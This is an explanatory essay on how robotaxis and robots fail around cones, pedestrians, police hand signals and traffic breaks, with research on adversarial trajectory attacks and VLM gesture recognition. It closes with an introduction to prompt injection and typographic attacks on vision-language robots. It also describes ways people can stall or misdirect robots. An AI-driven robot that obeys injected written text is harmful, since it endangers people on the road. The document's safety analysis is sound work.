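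Waymo resumed freeway trips in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026), but its cars continued to drive into closures. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. To reduce its cars' exposure to closures, Waymo restricted where they could drive. Three days after that change, on 9 November, three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), which counts 11 such incidents since the beginning of October.

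On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing the traffic. Waymo suspended its freeway service in every market. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, on the same day as a separate recall over police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

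Waymo says the US 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The 11 entries are few compared with the company's more than half a million trips a week, but most of those trips don't pass a closed freeway lane. A useful failure rate would divide the entries by the number of times a car encountered such a closure, but that number doesn't seem to be public. The incidents recurred after a pause, a recall and a new restriction, which is stronger evidence of a persistent fault than the total is.

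### What a cone means

According to the June recall notice, Waymo's cars could enter construction zones because they failed to recognise them, because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. In the second case, caution about one danger helped lead the car into another. The problem therefore seems to be more than too much caution in the city and too little on the freeway, and a setting in between may not fix it.

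A cone is an obstacle that a car must keep a certain distance from, but a row of cones can also close a lane, even when the gaps are wide enough to drive through. A planner that treats cones only as obstacles could stop for two boxes beside an open lane, yet drive between the cones of a closed one because it would hit nothing. Waymo's planner is not public, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but it would be consistent with cars that drove between cones without a collision.

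Wider margins would do little for such a planner. It needs to recognise what an arrangement of cones means, and any rule for doing so will sometimes miss a closed lane and sometimes mistake an open lane for a closed one. Suppose cars pass 10,000 sets of cones beside open lanes for every 100 that close the lane ahead. If the software recognises 99% of closures and mistakes 1% of open lanes for closed ones, the cars enter one closed lane and stop needlessly 100 times. A more cautious setting might recognise 99.9% of closures but mistake 5% of open lanes. The cars would then enter a closed lane a tenth as often but stop needlessly 500 times. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error does, and that differs between a quiet street and a freeway.

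These rates assume that cones appear by chance, so a 1% error rate gives no protection against someone who repeats an arrangement that works. Making cars more cautious around cones could therefore make roadworks safer but also make it easier for people to stop cars by placing cones deliberately.

Some improvements would reduce both errors, or reduce one without increasing the other. Apollo stopped for parked bicycles because its distance limit was so generous that it counted bicycles off the road as waiting in a lane. A more accurate test of a bicycle's position would prevent the stop without making the car less cautious around real traffic. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down, because a slower car needs less room. Software could also treat cones differently by location. People can easily walk up to a car with a cone on a city street, but rarely on a freeway,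 where a row of cones nearly always marks a closure by a road crew.

Regulators are watching for both errors. According to Infobae, California will not lift its freeway ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, and NHTSA has open reviews of the company's software that include unexpected blockages of public roads. Stopping at every cone might satisfy California, but it would cause more of the blockages that NHTSA is reviewing.

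## People who block, crowd or step out in front of robots

Unlike a cone, a person can watch how a robot reacts, move when it moves and come back the next day. The European project CityMobil2 ran an automated minibus in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. Within a few days, people had noticed that it stopped for any obstacle, and some began stepping in front of it on purpose. Most did it for fun, according to *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars* (Camara and Fox, 2020). The trick worked even when the sensors had no fault, because the minibus responded in the same safe way every time.

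### The game of chicken at a crossing

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the game of chicken, a standard example, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies this game to a pedestrian and a car that both need the same piece of road.

Suppose either side loses 1 point for a short wait and each loses 100 points in a collision. The numbers are made up, and the first figure in each cell is the pedestrian's result.

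| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

If the car yields with probability *y*, a pedestrian who steps out scores −100 × (1 − *y*) on average, while one who waits always scores −1. Stepping out is therefore better only when *y* is above 0.99. A pedestrian waits for human drivers who yield 95% of the time, because stepping out would lose 5 points on average, but loses nothing by stepping out in front of a car that always yields. Raising the collision penalty to 10,000 points moves the threshold to 0.9999, which a car that always yields still exceeds.

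Millard-Ball points out that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car removes that doubt. He adds that the car must have enough distance to brake, a condition the table leaves out.

The table has two outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. In one, the pedestrian steps out and the car yields. In the other, the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. In a third equilibrium, each side takes the risky option 1% of the time, so the two would collide in one encounter in 10,000. With a collision penalty of 10,000 points, the collision rate falls to one in 100 million.

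In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) worked out a fuller version in which a pedestrian and a car approach an unmarked crossing along rows of squares. Each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. Each loses a little for every turn that passes and a lot if they collide, and they can signal only by their positions. The best strategy for both always includes a small chance of a collision. Camara and Fox conclude in a later overview, *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, that a car programmed always to yield would make no progress through a series of pedestrians.

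Whether a car makes "no progress" depends on how often people step out in front of it. If each crossing holds the car for 6 seconds and somebody new steps out every 5 seconds, the car never leaves. If somebody steps out once a minute, it loses a tenth of its time. One person who refuses to move can also hold the car for as long as they stay there.

### Do people really play it this way?

Experiments give the theory mixed support. When volunteers played the crossing as a board game for Camara and Fox's group, they cared more about saving time than avoiding a crash, which the researchers attributed to the game being perfectly safe. Volunteers who faced a simulated car in virtual reality were more cautious and often let the car go first. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared four game-theoretic models and concluded that drivers and pedestrians don't follow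 the Nash equilibrium.

Millard-Ball forecast city centres where pedestrians cross at will and cars barely move. The forecast assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. That assumption was open to serious objection in 2016, but robotaxis are now easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs. Waymo nevertheless runs a busy service, so most people evidently don't use the advantage shown in the table. Perhaps they don't want to delay the passengers, or don't trust the car to stop. The forecast was also about streets where most cars are automated, which no large city has yet.

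The theory is better at explaining what a determined minority can do. A prankster enjoys stopping the car, so the payoff for stepping out is above zero and the prankster needs less certainty to do it. If the fun is worth 4 points, stepping out is better than waiting when *y* is above about 0.95.

### Stepping out too late for the car to stop

How dangerous it is to step out depends on distance. Camara and Fox divide the road in front of a car into zones. In the nearest, the crash zone, nobody can prevent a collision. It extends to

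*d*crash = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake and the second is the distance it needs to stop. Beyond a second, longer distance, pedestrians can get across without any help from the car:

*d*escape = *vt*p + *wv* / *v*p

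Here *t*p is the pedestrian's reaction time, *v*p their walking speed and *w* the width of the car. Camara and Fox call the range between the two distances the trust zone, where the pedestrian is safe only if the car brakes.

A car moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that reacts in half a second, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, has a crash zone about 12 metres long. The trust zone ends at about 24 metres for a pedestrian who takes a second to react and walks at 1.4 metres per second across the path of a car 2 metres wide. At half the speed, the car's crash zone shrinks to about 4 metres. Driving slowly near people therefore protects them, but it also makes it less risky for them to stop the car for fun.

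A robot can't avoid hitting a person who jumps into its crash zone, whatever its software does. Even a robot that has always yielded can hit someone who misjudges the distance or is shoved by a friend.

### Crowds, jumpers and children

People have since blocked commercial robots and jumped out in front of them. In 2025, a crowd in San Francisco stalled Waymo cars. In September 2026, a man repeatedly jumped in front of a Tesla Cybercab, the company's two-seat robotaxi, and in October someone was arrested in Philadelphia over a blocked delivery robot. The man in Denver who trapped Waymo cars with cones also stopped his own car in front of them.

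These cases show that ordinary people can stop a robot from moving, but not how often they do. The conduct alone also doesn't establish a motive. Repeatedly jumping in front of a car is hard to explain as an accident, but it could be a prank, a protest or a test of the brakes. A crowd can stop cars unintentionally by filling the street. An arrest is evidence only of what the police suspected, which a court may not confirm.

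In the best-known field study of deliberate obstruction, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić and colleagues ran a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping centre, where groups of children kept blocking its path and some insulted or hit it. Polite requests to let it through did little. The team then used records of how visitors moved to estimate when this behaviour was likely, and programmed the robot to leave early and head towards adults. The children found the same weakness as the passengers and passers-by in La Rochelle, though they weren't trying to defeat any software.

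Leaving early works because a robot has more options before a group has surrounded it, but it also lets people who want the robot gone get their way. This tactic suits a robot that can do its job anywhere in a shopping centre. A delivery robot with an address to reach can only take another street or come back later, and a robotaxi in a traffic lane may not be able to do either.

### When no path looks safe

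A robot can also stop among people who aren't trying to block it. Its planner searches for a path that avoids everyone's predicted movements, and those predictions become less certain the further ahead they go.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.4 metres per second in a corridor 4 metres wide, and the robot can predict their direction only to within 20 degrees either way. After one second, they could be anywhere in a band about 1 metre wide. After four seconds, the band is 3.8 metres wide and fills almost the whole corridor. If the planner accepts only paths that are almost certain to be clear, it finds none and the robot waits. In 2010, Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem.

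More accurate forecasting of people's movements helps robots less than one might expect. A person in a corridor adjusts their path to the robot's. Both move over a little, which opens a gap that neither would have found by treating the other as a moving obstacle. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that, in planners that forecast first and plan second, a more accurate prediction model did not lead to better navigation.

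Camara and Fox use the same name for a car that can't advance because pedestrians keep exploiting its caution, though the cause is almost the opposite. The robot in the corridor freezes because it can't predict how people will move. Pedestrians in La Rochelle could predict the minibus's caution, and that is how it got stuck. Better models of human movement may help the corridor robot, but they wouldn't stop someone from deliberately standing in front of the minibus.

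People who want to stop a robot can also exploit its uncertainty about where they will move. Weaving, stopping and turning back all widen the range of paths they might plausibly take, and a few people doing this can cover a pavement with predicted paths without touching the robot or standing directly in its way.

### Movements that produce a false forecast

The simplest attack on prediction is to walk towards the kerb as if to cross and then stop, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. Whether the forecast was wrong is debatable, since many people who walk like that do cross. A car could wait for more evidence, and Camara and Fox's group found from real crossings that it should observe about 7 to 10 cues before acting. But each extra cue takes time, and a car that brakes too late may hit someone who really is crossing.

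Researchers have also computed misleading movements. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that forecast the next positions of several pedestrians from their recent ones. People rarely walk into each other, so a good model should rarely forecast that they will. The attack, S-ATTack, searches for the smallest shifts in one pedestrian's recorded positions, up to 20 centimetres each, that make the model forecast a collision with somebody else.

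| Prediction model | Forecasts with a collision, original paths | Forecasts with a collision, altered paths | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional-Pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

Shifts computed on one model often worked on another, producing collisions in 41% to 88% of forecasts. An older model with an explicit rule that people avoid each other had collisions in at most 1.3% of forecasts, though it is less accurate in general. Training the Directional-Pooling model further on altered paths cut its collision rate under a weaker version of the attack from 37.3% to 14.7%, but made its ordinary forecasts slightly worse.

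The results are better evidence about the models than about what a pedestrian could do. Nobody can follow a computed path to within 4 centimetres, and a robot would not measure their position that precisely, since Saadatnejad and colleagues note that leading methods misplace people by more than 20 centimetres on average. Random shifts of about that size raised Directional-Pooling's collision rate only from 7.3% to 17.6%. The forecast collisions were also between two pedestrians, and no robot took part, so the study doesn't show that any robot would have braked.

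*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a complete system, but with a car as the attacker. The program alters one vehicle's recent path to mislead another vehicle's forecasts, keeping acceleration and steering within the limits of a real car so that somebody could drive the path. Across four versions of two prediction models, the average error rose by 70% to 85%. An earlier attack had almost no effect once the team held it to the same physical limits, which suggests that much of its apparent strength came from impossible manoeuvres.

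The team then connected the forecasts to two planners and ran them through 150 recorded traffic scenes. When the planners made one six-second plan and followed it, the attack led to 26 collisions under one planner and 10 under the other. When they replanned every half second, the counts fell to 12 and 7. In one scene, the false forecast forced the car to stop, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

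In the simulation that produced that rear-end collision, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react, whereas a real driver behind might have braked. The attacker also had full access to the model and knew in advance how every other vehicle would move. Both studies tested models that are now several years old, and neither had a person perform the misleading movement in front of a working robot. Later experiments with robots have focused more on coping with odd movement than on computing movements that mislead. For now, a simple feint is a more realistic threat than a computed movement because it doesn't require a model or precision.

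### Giving unpredictable people more room

One response is to identify who is behaving oddly and treat only them with extra caution. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, modified a robot controller called SARL, which learns by trial and error in simulation. They added random movement to the simulated pedestrians during training and taught a small network to estimate, from each person's recent path, how far that person departs from normal walking. The estimate, *ρ*, runs from 0 to 1. The training then penalised the robot for coming closer to a person than

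*d* = *ρ* + 0.2 metres

so that an ordinary walker gets 20 centimetres and somebody with a score of 0.5 gets 70.

In 100 simulated scenes with up to 20 pedestrians, the original controller had 153 collisions and the modified one had 28. The share of successful trips rose from 74% to 87%. Most of the improvement came from the more varied training, which alone cut collisions to 39. Adding the estimate without the distance rule raised them to 84. Keeping a larger fixed distance from everybody wasn't a good substitute, because the robot often ran out of time.

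Even the best version collided with somebody in 11% of trips, although the pedestrians' behaviour was varied rather than hostile. The team also tried the controller on a TurtleBot, a small research robot with one forward-facing camera. The robot kept further away from people who stood still or stopped suddenly, which its training hadn't included. The team didn't test zigzagging or other erratic walking because the robot processed images too slowly and its view was too narrow.

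They acknowledge that keeping a distance is less effective in tight spaces. Pranksters could also exploit it. Giving erratic people more room makes collisions less likely, but it also lets anyone willing to act erratically steer the robot. On a narrow pavement, the extra clearance may be enough to stop the robot, so the method may make denial of service easier.

### Planning for people who react

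Samavi and colleagues address the freezing robot more directly, by including people's reactions in the plan. Their planner, SICNav, assumes that each person picks the walking velocity *v* closest to the one they would prefer, *v*pref, while avoiding a collision:

*v** = arg min ‖*v* − *v*pref‖², over the velocities that avoid a collision

The velocities that avoid a collision depend on where the robot goes, so SICNav works out the robot's path and everyone's reactions together. It can plan to approach a doorway slowly because the person standing there is likely to step aside. A separate constraint keeps the robot from planning a path through anybody.

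The team compared SICNav with other planners in 500 simulated scenes for each setting. The table shows how often each robot froze. In the first two columns, the simulated people follow the rule that SICNav assumes, and in the last they follow a different one.

| Planner | 3 people, same rule | 5 people, same rule | 5 people, different rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICNav | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Same planner, assuming people never react | 5% | 7% | 5% |
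| RGL, a learned controller | 6% | 48% | 80% |
| DWA, an older method that reacts to obstacles | 55% | 50% | 14% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because only the assumption about people differs. Modelling their reactions reduced freezing by a factor of three to five, but the simpler planner did not freeze often. The learned controller got much worse when people followed an unfamiliar rule, the kind of failure Pohland and colleagues set out to fix.

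The researchers also made 80 runs with a 20-kilogram wheeled robot and one to three people crossing a room. With three people, SICNav strayed an average of 17 centimetres from the shortest path, compared with 27 centimetres for the planner that assumed people would not react, and spent about half as long too close to somebody. With one or two people, SICNav spent slightly longer too close than the other planner. A motion-capture system tracked everyone's position, so the robot did not have to detect people with its own sensors.

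In another filmed scene, two people walked straight at the robot and refused to make way. The robot's navigation system, SICNav, at first predicted that they would go around. It updates its plan ten times a second, and when they kept coming, it made the robot reverse. The robot backed away for about eight seconds, and neither person touched it. After they stopped, it drove around one of them and continued to its goal.

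This is a good result for safety, because the wrong forecast did not cause a collision. But the method did not stop two people from moving the robot wherever they liked for as long as they liked. The space behind the robot was clear, and if there had been a wall or a busy road there, it would have had nowhere safe to go.

### The case against pushing through

In Fox's model, which is based on the game of chicken, a car with no other way to deter people must sometimes refuse to yield, so that they can't be certain it will stop. Few people would accept this remedy, and Camara and Fox call it "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution". People soon stop believing a threat that is never carried out, so the software would occasionally have to hit someone. Making the probability tiny would reduce the number of victims, but the company would still have decided that its cars should sometimes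 hit people.

One proposal is to replace a rare, severe penalty with frequent, mild ones. In its payoff table, a 1% risk of losing 100 points deters a pedestrian as much as a certain loss of 1 point. The suggested penalties include sounding the horn and spraying water, but the proposal focuses on making over-assertive pedestrians uncomfortable by driving into their personal space, which for most people extends to about 1.2 metres.

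Punishing people who block a robot is difficult because the robot has to judge them by where they are standing. The person in its way may be a prankster, but may also be a child, someone who has fallen, a blind pedestrian who hasn't noticed it, or a paramedic at work. A frightened person may step backwards into traffic. Some pranksters would also enjoy being sprayed.

SICNav's slow approach to a doorway is easier to defend, because the robot gives people a chance to move and backs off if they don't. But anyone who knows this can simply stay put. A robot that never risks contact therefore can't force its way past a person determined to stop it, however good its forecasts are. It can go around, leave, or call for remote assistance.

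Deterring this behaviour is left to people and institutions. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes one possible future from Millard-Ball's paper in which cities put up fences, fine people for crossing and hold them liable for collisions. These measures would restrain pranksters but also take away everyone else's freedom to cross the street. A narrower law against deliberately obstructing a robot would avoid that, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

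## Gestures and the problem of who may direct a robot

A robot should obey a police officer who stands in its way at a junction and raises a hand, but a prankster can make the same gesture. To respond correctly to both, the robot has to detect the gesture, work out what it means and whom it is for, judge whether the person has the authority to give the order, and remember the order if the person disappears from view.

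Failing at any one of these four tasks is enough to cause trouble. If software succeeded at each task 98% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would handle only about 92% of officers correctly.

Waymo began teaching its cars to recognise hand gestures in 2016, starting with cyclists' signals, according to Digital Trends. In 2019 it released a video of a van at a junction with a dead traffic light. Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light* (2019) describes the van stopping, then following an officer's hand motions. Digital Trends adds that the van followed them partly because it had already detected that the light was out. The dead light therefore helped to establish the officer's authority.

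### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account in its summary of Waymo's recall filing. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car followed an officer's directions until something hid the officer.

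The car detected the officer's signal, classified it correctly and obeyed it, but then failed to retain it. Nobody was trying to deceive the car. The order mattered most at the moment the car lost it, because an officer in the middle of a junction can often see vehicles that a waiting car can't detect.

It is unclear how Waymo's software stored the order, but a simple design would fail in this way. Suppose the software attaches the order to its track of the officer and deletes a track after three seconds without detecting the person. A 12-metre bus crossing at 3 metres per second hides the officer for at least four seconds, so the software deletes the track and the order with it before the bus has passed.

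Waymo started sending out a software update in mid-September, finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. Like the recall over closed freeway lanes, this one covers the whole driverless fleet. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. As with the freeway incidents, the count alone doesn't give a failure rate.

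An earlier recall is a reason for caution about the fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after the company said the update was in place.

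A car could keep a stop order in force until an officer signals it to go, but officers sometimes finish their work and leave without waving to every car. The car would then wait indefinitely, as Apollo's planner did for parked bicycles. An impostor could also exploit this rule by raising a hand once and walking away. The software needs to distinguish an officer who has left from one who is standing behind a bus. It could check whether the officer reappears once the view is clear, or whether the cars alongside have started to move.

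### A moving roadblock

On 6 November, the day Waymo finished its hand-signal update, one of its cars tried to get past the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280, near San Francisco. Officers were running a traffic break while they cleared debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them so that crews can work on the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the usual form as a patrol car with its lights on weaving slowly across every lane.

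A passenger in another vehicle filmed the incident. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. It eventually stayed back with the other traffic. This wasn't an attack either, but it contributed to California's freeway ban.

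The car evidently detected the patrol cars, since it didn't hit them, but it probably failed to interpret their movements. In a traffic break, the way the patrol cars drive is itself the order, much as a row of cones can close a lane even when a car would fit between them. Software that treats patrol cars only as slow vehicles may try to pass them. The hand-signal update was meant for junctions, so the incident is weak evidence of whether it works.

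Evidence on how the cars usually respond to police is mixed. Hawkins (2024) reports in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* that an independent evaluation by the testing company TÜV SÜD found Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals. But in a publication by the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, a police official said that the cars in San Francisco have "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". In one case, a Waymo stopped for a motorcycle officer at a junction, then drove round the officer into a lane reserved for a motorcade.

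Both accounts can be right, since an evaluation can show that a car is able to follow a hand signal while officers remember the times it didn't. The police official gave no count, and the evaluation came well over a year before the May crash, so the software may have changed since. According to Live in the Future, by July 2026 NHTSA's head was complaining in a public letter of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

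### Testing models on traffic gestures

Robotaxi companies can train gesture software on their own recordings. Researchers have been studying whether general-purpose vision-language models can interpret gestures without such training, partly because gestures are rare, which makes examples hard to collect. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly with drivers in only 2.7% of crossings.

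Bossen and colleagues made two sets of videos. For the first, one actor stood against a white wall, 1 to 2 metres from a camera, and performed eight short sequences that included "stop", "reverse", "follow" and standing idle. Two sequences combined a stop signal for the car with a signal for other traffic to move. For the second, the team recorded 18 videos from a Tesla as police directed traffic during a bicycle race. They used only the acted videos in the evaluation.

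They split the acted videos into 62 clips of eight frames each, or about a quarter of a second, and asked three models to choose among nine categories. As a baseline, they sorted written descriptions by licensed drivers into the same categories. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of a model's "stop" answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of real stop gestures it finds:

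*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

They then averaged the scores over the categories.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers | 72% | 0.70 | Best on "left", "reverse" and "stop" |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 | Confused "reverse" with "stop" and "left" with "forward" |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 | Answered "stop" for 56 of 62 clips |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 | Answered "hail" for 53 of 62 clips |

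Qwen2's result is what one would expect from a model that can hardly tell the gestures apart. If a third of the clips show a stop gesture, a model that always answers "stop" has an accuracy of 33%. Its recall for "stop" is 1 and its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5 for that category and 0 for the others. The average F1, weighted by the number of clips in each category, is 0.17, the same as Qwen2's.

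The drivers' score of 0.70 probably understates human ability, because a quarter of a second is very little time to interpret a wave and a driver at a junction can watch for longer. However, the drivers who wrote the descriptions had an advantage over the models, because they had seen the whole videos and knew their titles. The test also used only one actor in one room, and the models were small enough to run on one graphics card.

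The team tried two other measures. The first compared the wording of the models' descriptions with a reference description, but the drivers averaged 0.54 and the models 0.44 to 0.50, so it barely separated the drivers from the models. For the second, someone acted out the descriptions of the "reverse" video, and the team measured how far the poses differed from the original. The models' descriptions led to larger errors than the reference did, but one video is too few to rank the models.

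Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on videos of real streets. Only 23 of the 346 videos in their public dataset contained an explicit gesture to the car. They added 23 videos in which pedestrians only looked at the car and 23 in which pedestrians neither gestured nor looked at it. They then gave the model three differently worded prompts and took the majority answer.

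GPT-4o clearly recognised the gesture in only 2 of the 23 videos that had one. It was wrong or uncertain about the other 21, and in 16 of those the gesture was small or quick, such as a nod or a hand raised to the waist. It was also wrong or uncertain about 26 of the 46 videos without a gesture. In four of those 26, people were doing something unrelated with their hands, such as holding a phone or adjusting a hat.

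Tran and colleagues designed the test to find out why the model failed rather than to measure a general error rate. They gave the model 50 frames from each gesture video but only 10 from each of the others, which makes the two sets hard to compare. A model would probably detect more of an officer's signals than a pedestrian's nods because the signals are usually larger, but a prankster can make large signals too.

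Both studies used models released by January 2025, and newer ones may do better. Sound could also help. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, argue for adding microphones, because a whistle or a shout can clarify an ambiguous gesture or reach the car when its source is hidden. In the May crash, a whistle might have let the car detect that the officer was still there. Greer and colleagues acknowledge that background noise and privacy are problems. Another is that anyone can buy a whistle, so hearing one doesn't show that the person using it has authority to direct the car.

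### What a uniform proves

Bossen and colleagues tested whether a model could tell what a gesture meant, and Tran and colleagues tested whether it could tell if someone had directed a gesture at the car. Neither study measured whether a model could judge if the person gesturing had authority to direct the car, so a model could score perfectly on both and still follow anyone's gestures. Hogan raises the question of authority when he asks what happens if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light isn't a police officer.

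A reflective vest helps a robot distinguish someone with a genuine reason to direct traffic from a passer-by who happens to wave, but it does little to expose an impostor, who wears one because genuine traffic directors do. As a made-up example, suppose 95% of genuine directors wear a vest, compared with 1% of waving passers-by and 90% of impostors. Seeing a vest then multiplies the odds that the person is genuine rather than a passer-by by 95, but the odds that they are genuine rather than an impostor by only about 1.06.

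A police uniform is harder to obtain than a vest, and the penalties for impersonating an officer will deter some pranksters. A patrol car with its lights on is even harder to fake. A hand-held stop sign is weak evidence of authority, because a sign detector can't tell whether the person holding it is authorised to do so. Robots that treat text as instructions can also be misled by written commands. The best evidence may be something an impostor can't easily arrange, such as a dead traffic light or a line of human drivers who are already obeying. But anyone can walk into a junction during a power cut and start directing traffic, and some of the people who do so are helping.

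How much proof a robot should require depends on the order. If *p* is the probability that the order is genuine, *F* the harm from obeying a false order and *I* the harm from ignoring a genuine one, obeying does less harm on average when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *I*)

Suppose that obeying a false order to stop does 1 point of harm by delaying a self-driving car, and ignoring a genuine one does 100 points because the car may hit someone. The car should then stop if the chance that the order is genuine is above about 1%. For an order to drive through a red light, the harms are reversed, so the car should obey only if that chance is above about 99%. If the car can also check the junction with its own sensors, and this reduces the expected harm of obeying a false order to 5 points, the threshold falls to about 83%.

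This rule protects people well but does little against denial of service. A car that stops for a 1% chance will stop for almost anyone who raises a hand convincingly, including a bystander trying to warn it about a crash. Pranksters can already stop the car by standing in front of it, but a gesture lets them do so from the safety of the pavement. False orders to go, turn or follow are more dangerous because they can send the car somewhere it would not otherwise have gone.

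A useful test would have the same actor make the same gesture in a uniform, a vest and ordinary clothes, at junctions with working and broken lights. It would need to count how often the car refuses genuine orders as well as how often it obeys false ones, because a car that ignored everybody would get a perfect score on false orders alone.

### Confirming an order by other means

Instead of judging appearances, a car could confirm the order through a channel that an impostor can't use. An officer could carry a device that sends a radio message signed with a secret key that only approved devices hold. The car would check the signature and reject a forged message. The message would also have to include the time and place, so that the car could reject a recording played back later or elsewhere.

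A signed radio signal would prove that an approved device is nearby, which a vest cannot do. The car would still have to match the signal to a figure in the camera image, because the person waving may not be the one carrying the device. Every police force, road crew and school crossing patrol would need devices, and someone would have to cancel stolen ones quickly. The scheme also protects a car only if the car refuses unsigned orders, since an impostor could otherwise simply go without a device. But a car that refuses unsigned orders will also ignore a bystander directing traffic at a crash.

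A message from a police control room avoids some of this, because the car doesn't have to identify any individual. It could have helped on Interstate 280, where, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the highway patrol told reporters that it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. California already has a digital channel for emergencies. Since July 2026, officials have been able to mark out an area that driverless cars must leave within two minutes. Live in the Future argues that even this limit is unrealistic, since the first two of the six steps could use up most of the time and a car boxed in by traffic can't leave at all. Yet two minutes is too slow for directing traffic at a junction, where an officer may change the signal several times in that period.

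A remote operator can use common sense that the software lacks. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee about the role of remote operators when its cars meet unusual situations. But an operator who has only the car's video can be deceived by the same uniform. To check who is wearing it, the operator would have to speak to the person or call the police, and the police official in San Francisco complained that Waymo's cars have no external voice link. A power cut would also produce many requests for remote help at once. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions where the signals had failed.

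Confirming that an order is genuine is most useful for orders that can wait. A car could immediately obey any plausible signal to stop, and seek confirmation only before doing something that would normally be illegal or dangerous, such as driving through a red light. An impostor could still delay the car at the junction for as long as the check took.

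## Written commands and images that steer language-model robots

Like a hand signal, a written sign can give a robot an order. Some robots now run on vision-language models (VLMs), which can read such signs. Designers use VLMs for tasks such as picking a drone's landing site or turning a request to sort fruit into a list of movements, because these models can handle situations that nobody programmed. An ordinary sign detector only matches a sign to a category it learned, while a VLM also processes any words on it, whoever wrote them.

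In prompt injection, a model treats text as an instruction when it should only observe it. In a typographic attack, a false name written on or near an object makes the model misidentify the object.

### Why a sign can work like an instruction

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the usual structure of a VLM as

*y* = *f*ₗ( *f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*) )

Here *p* is the written prompt, which contains the robot's task, and *I* is the camera image. The text component *f*ₜ converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and the vision component *f*ᵥ converts the image into lists of the same kind. A language model, *f*ₗ, processes both together to produce the answer *y*.

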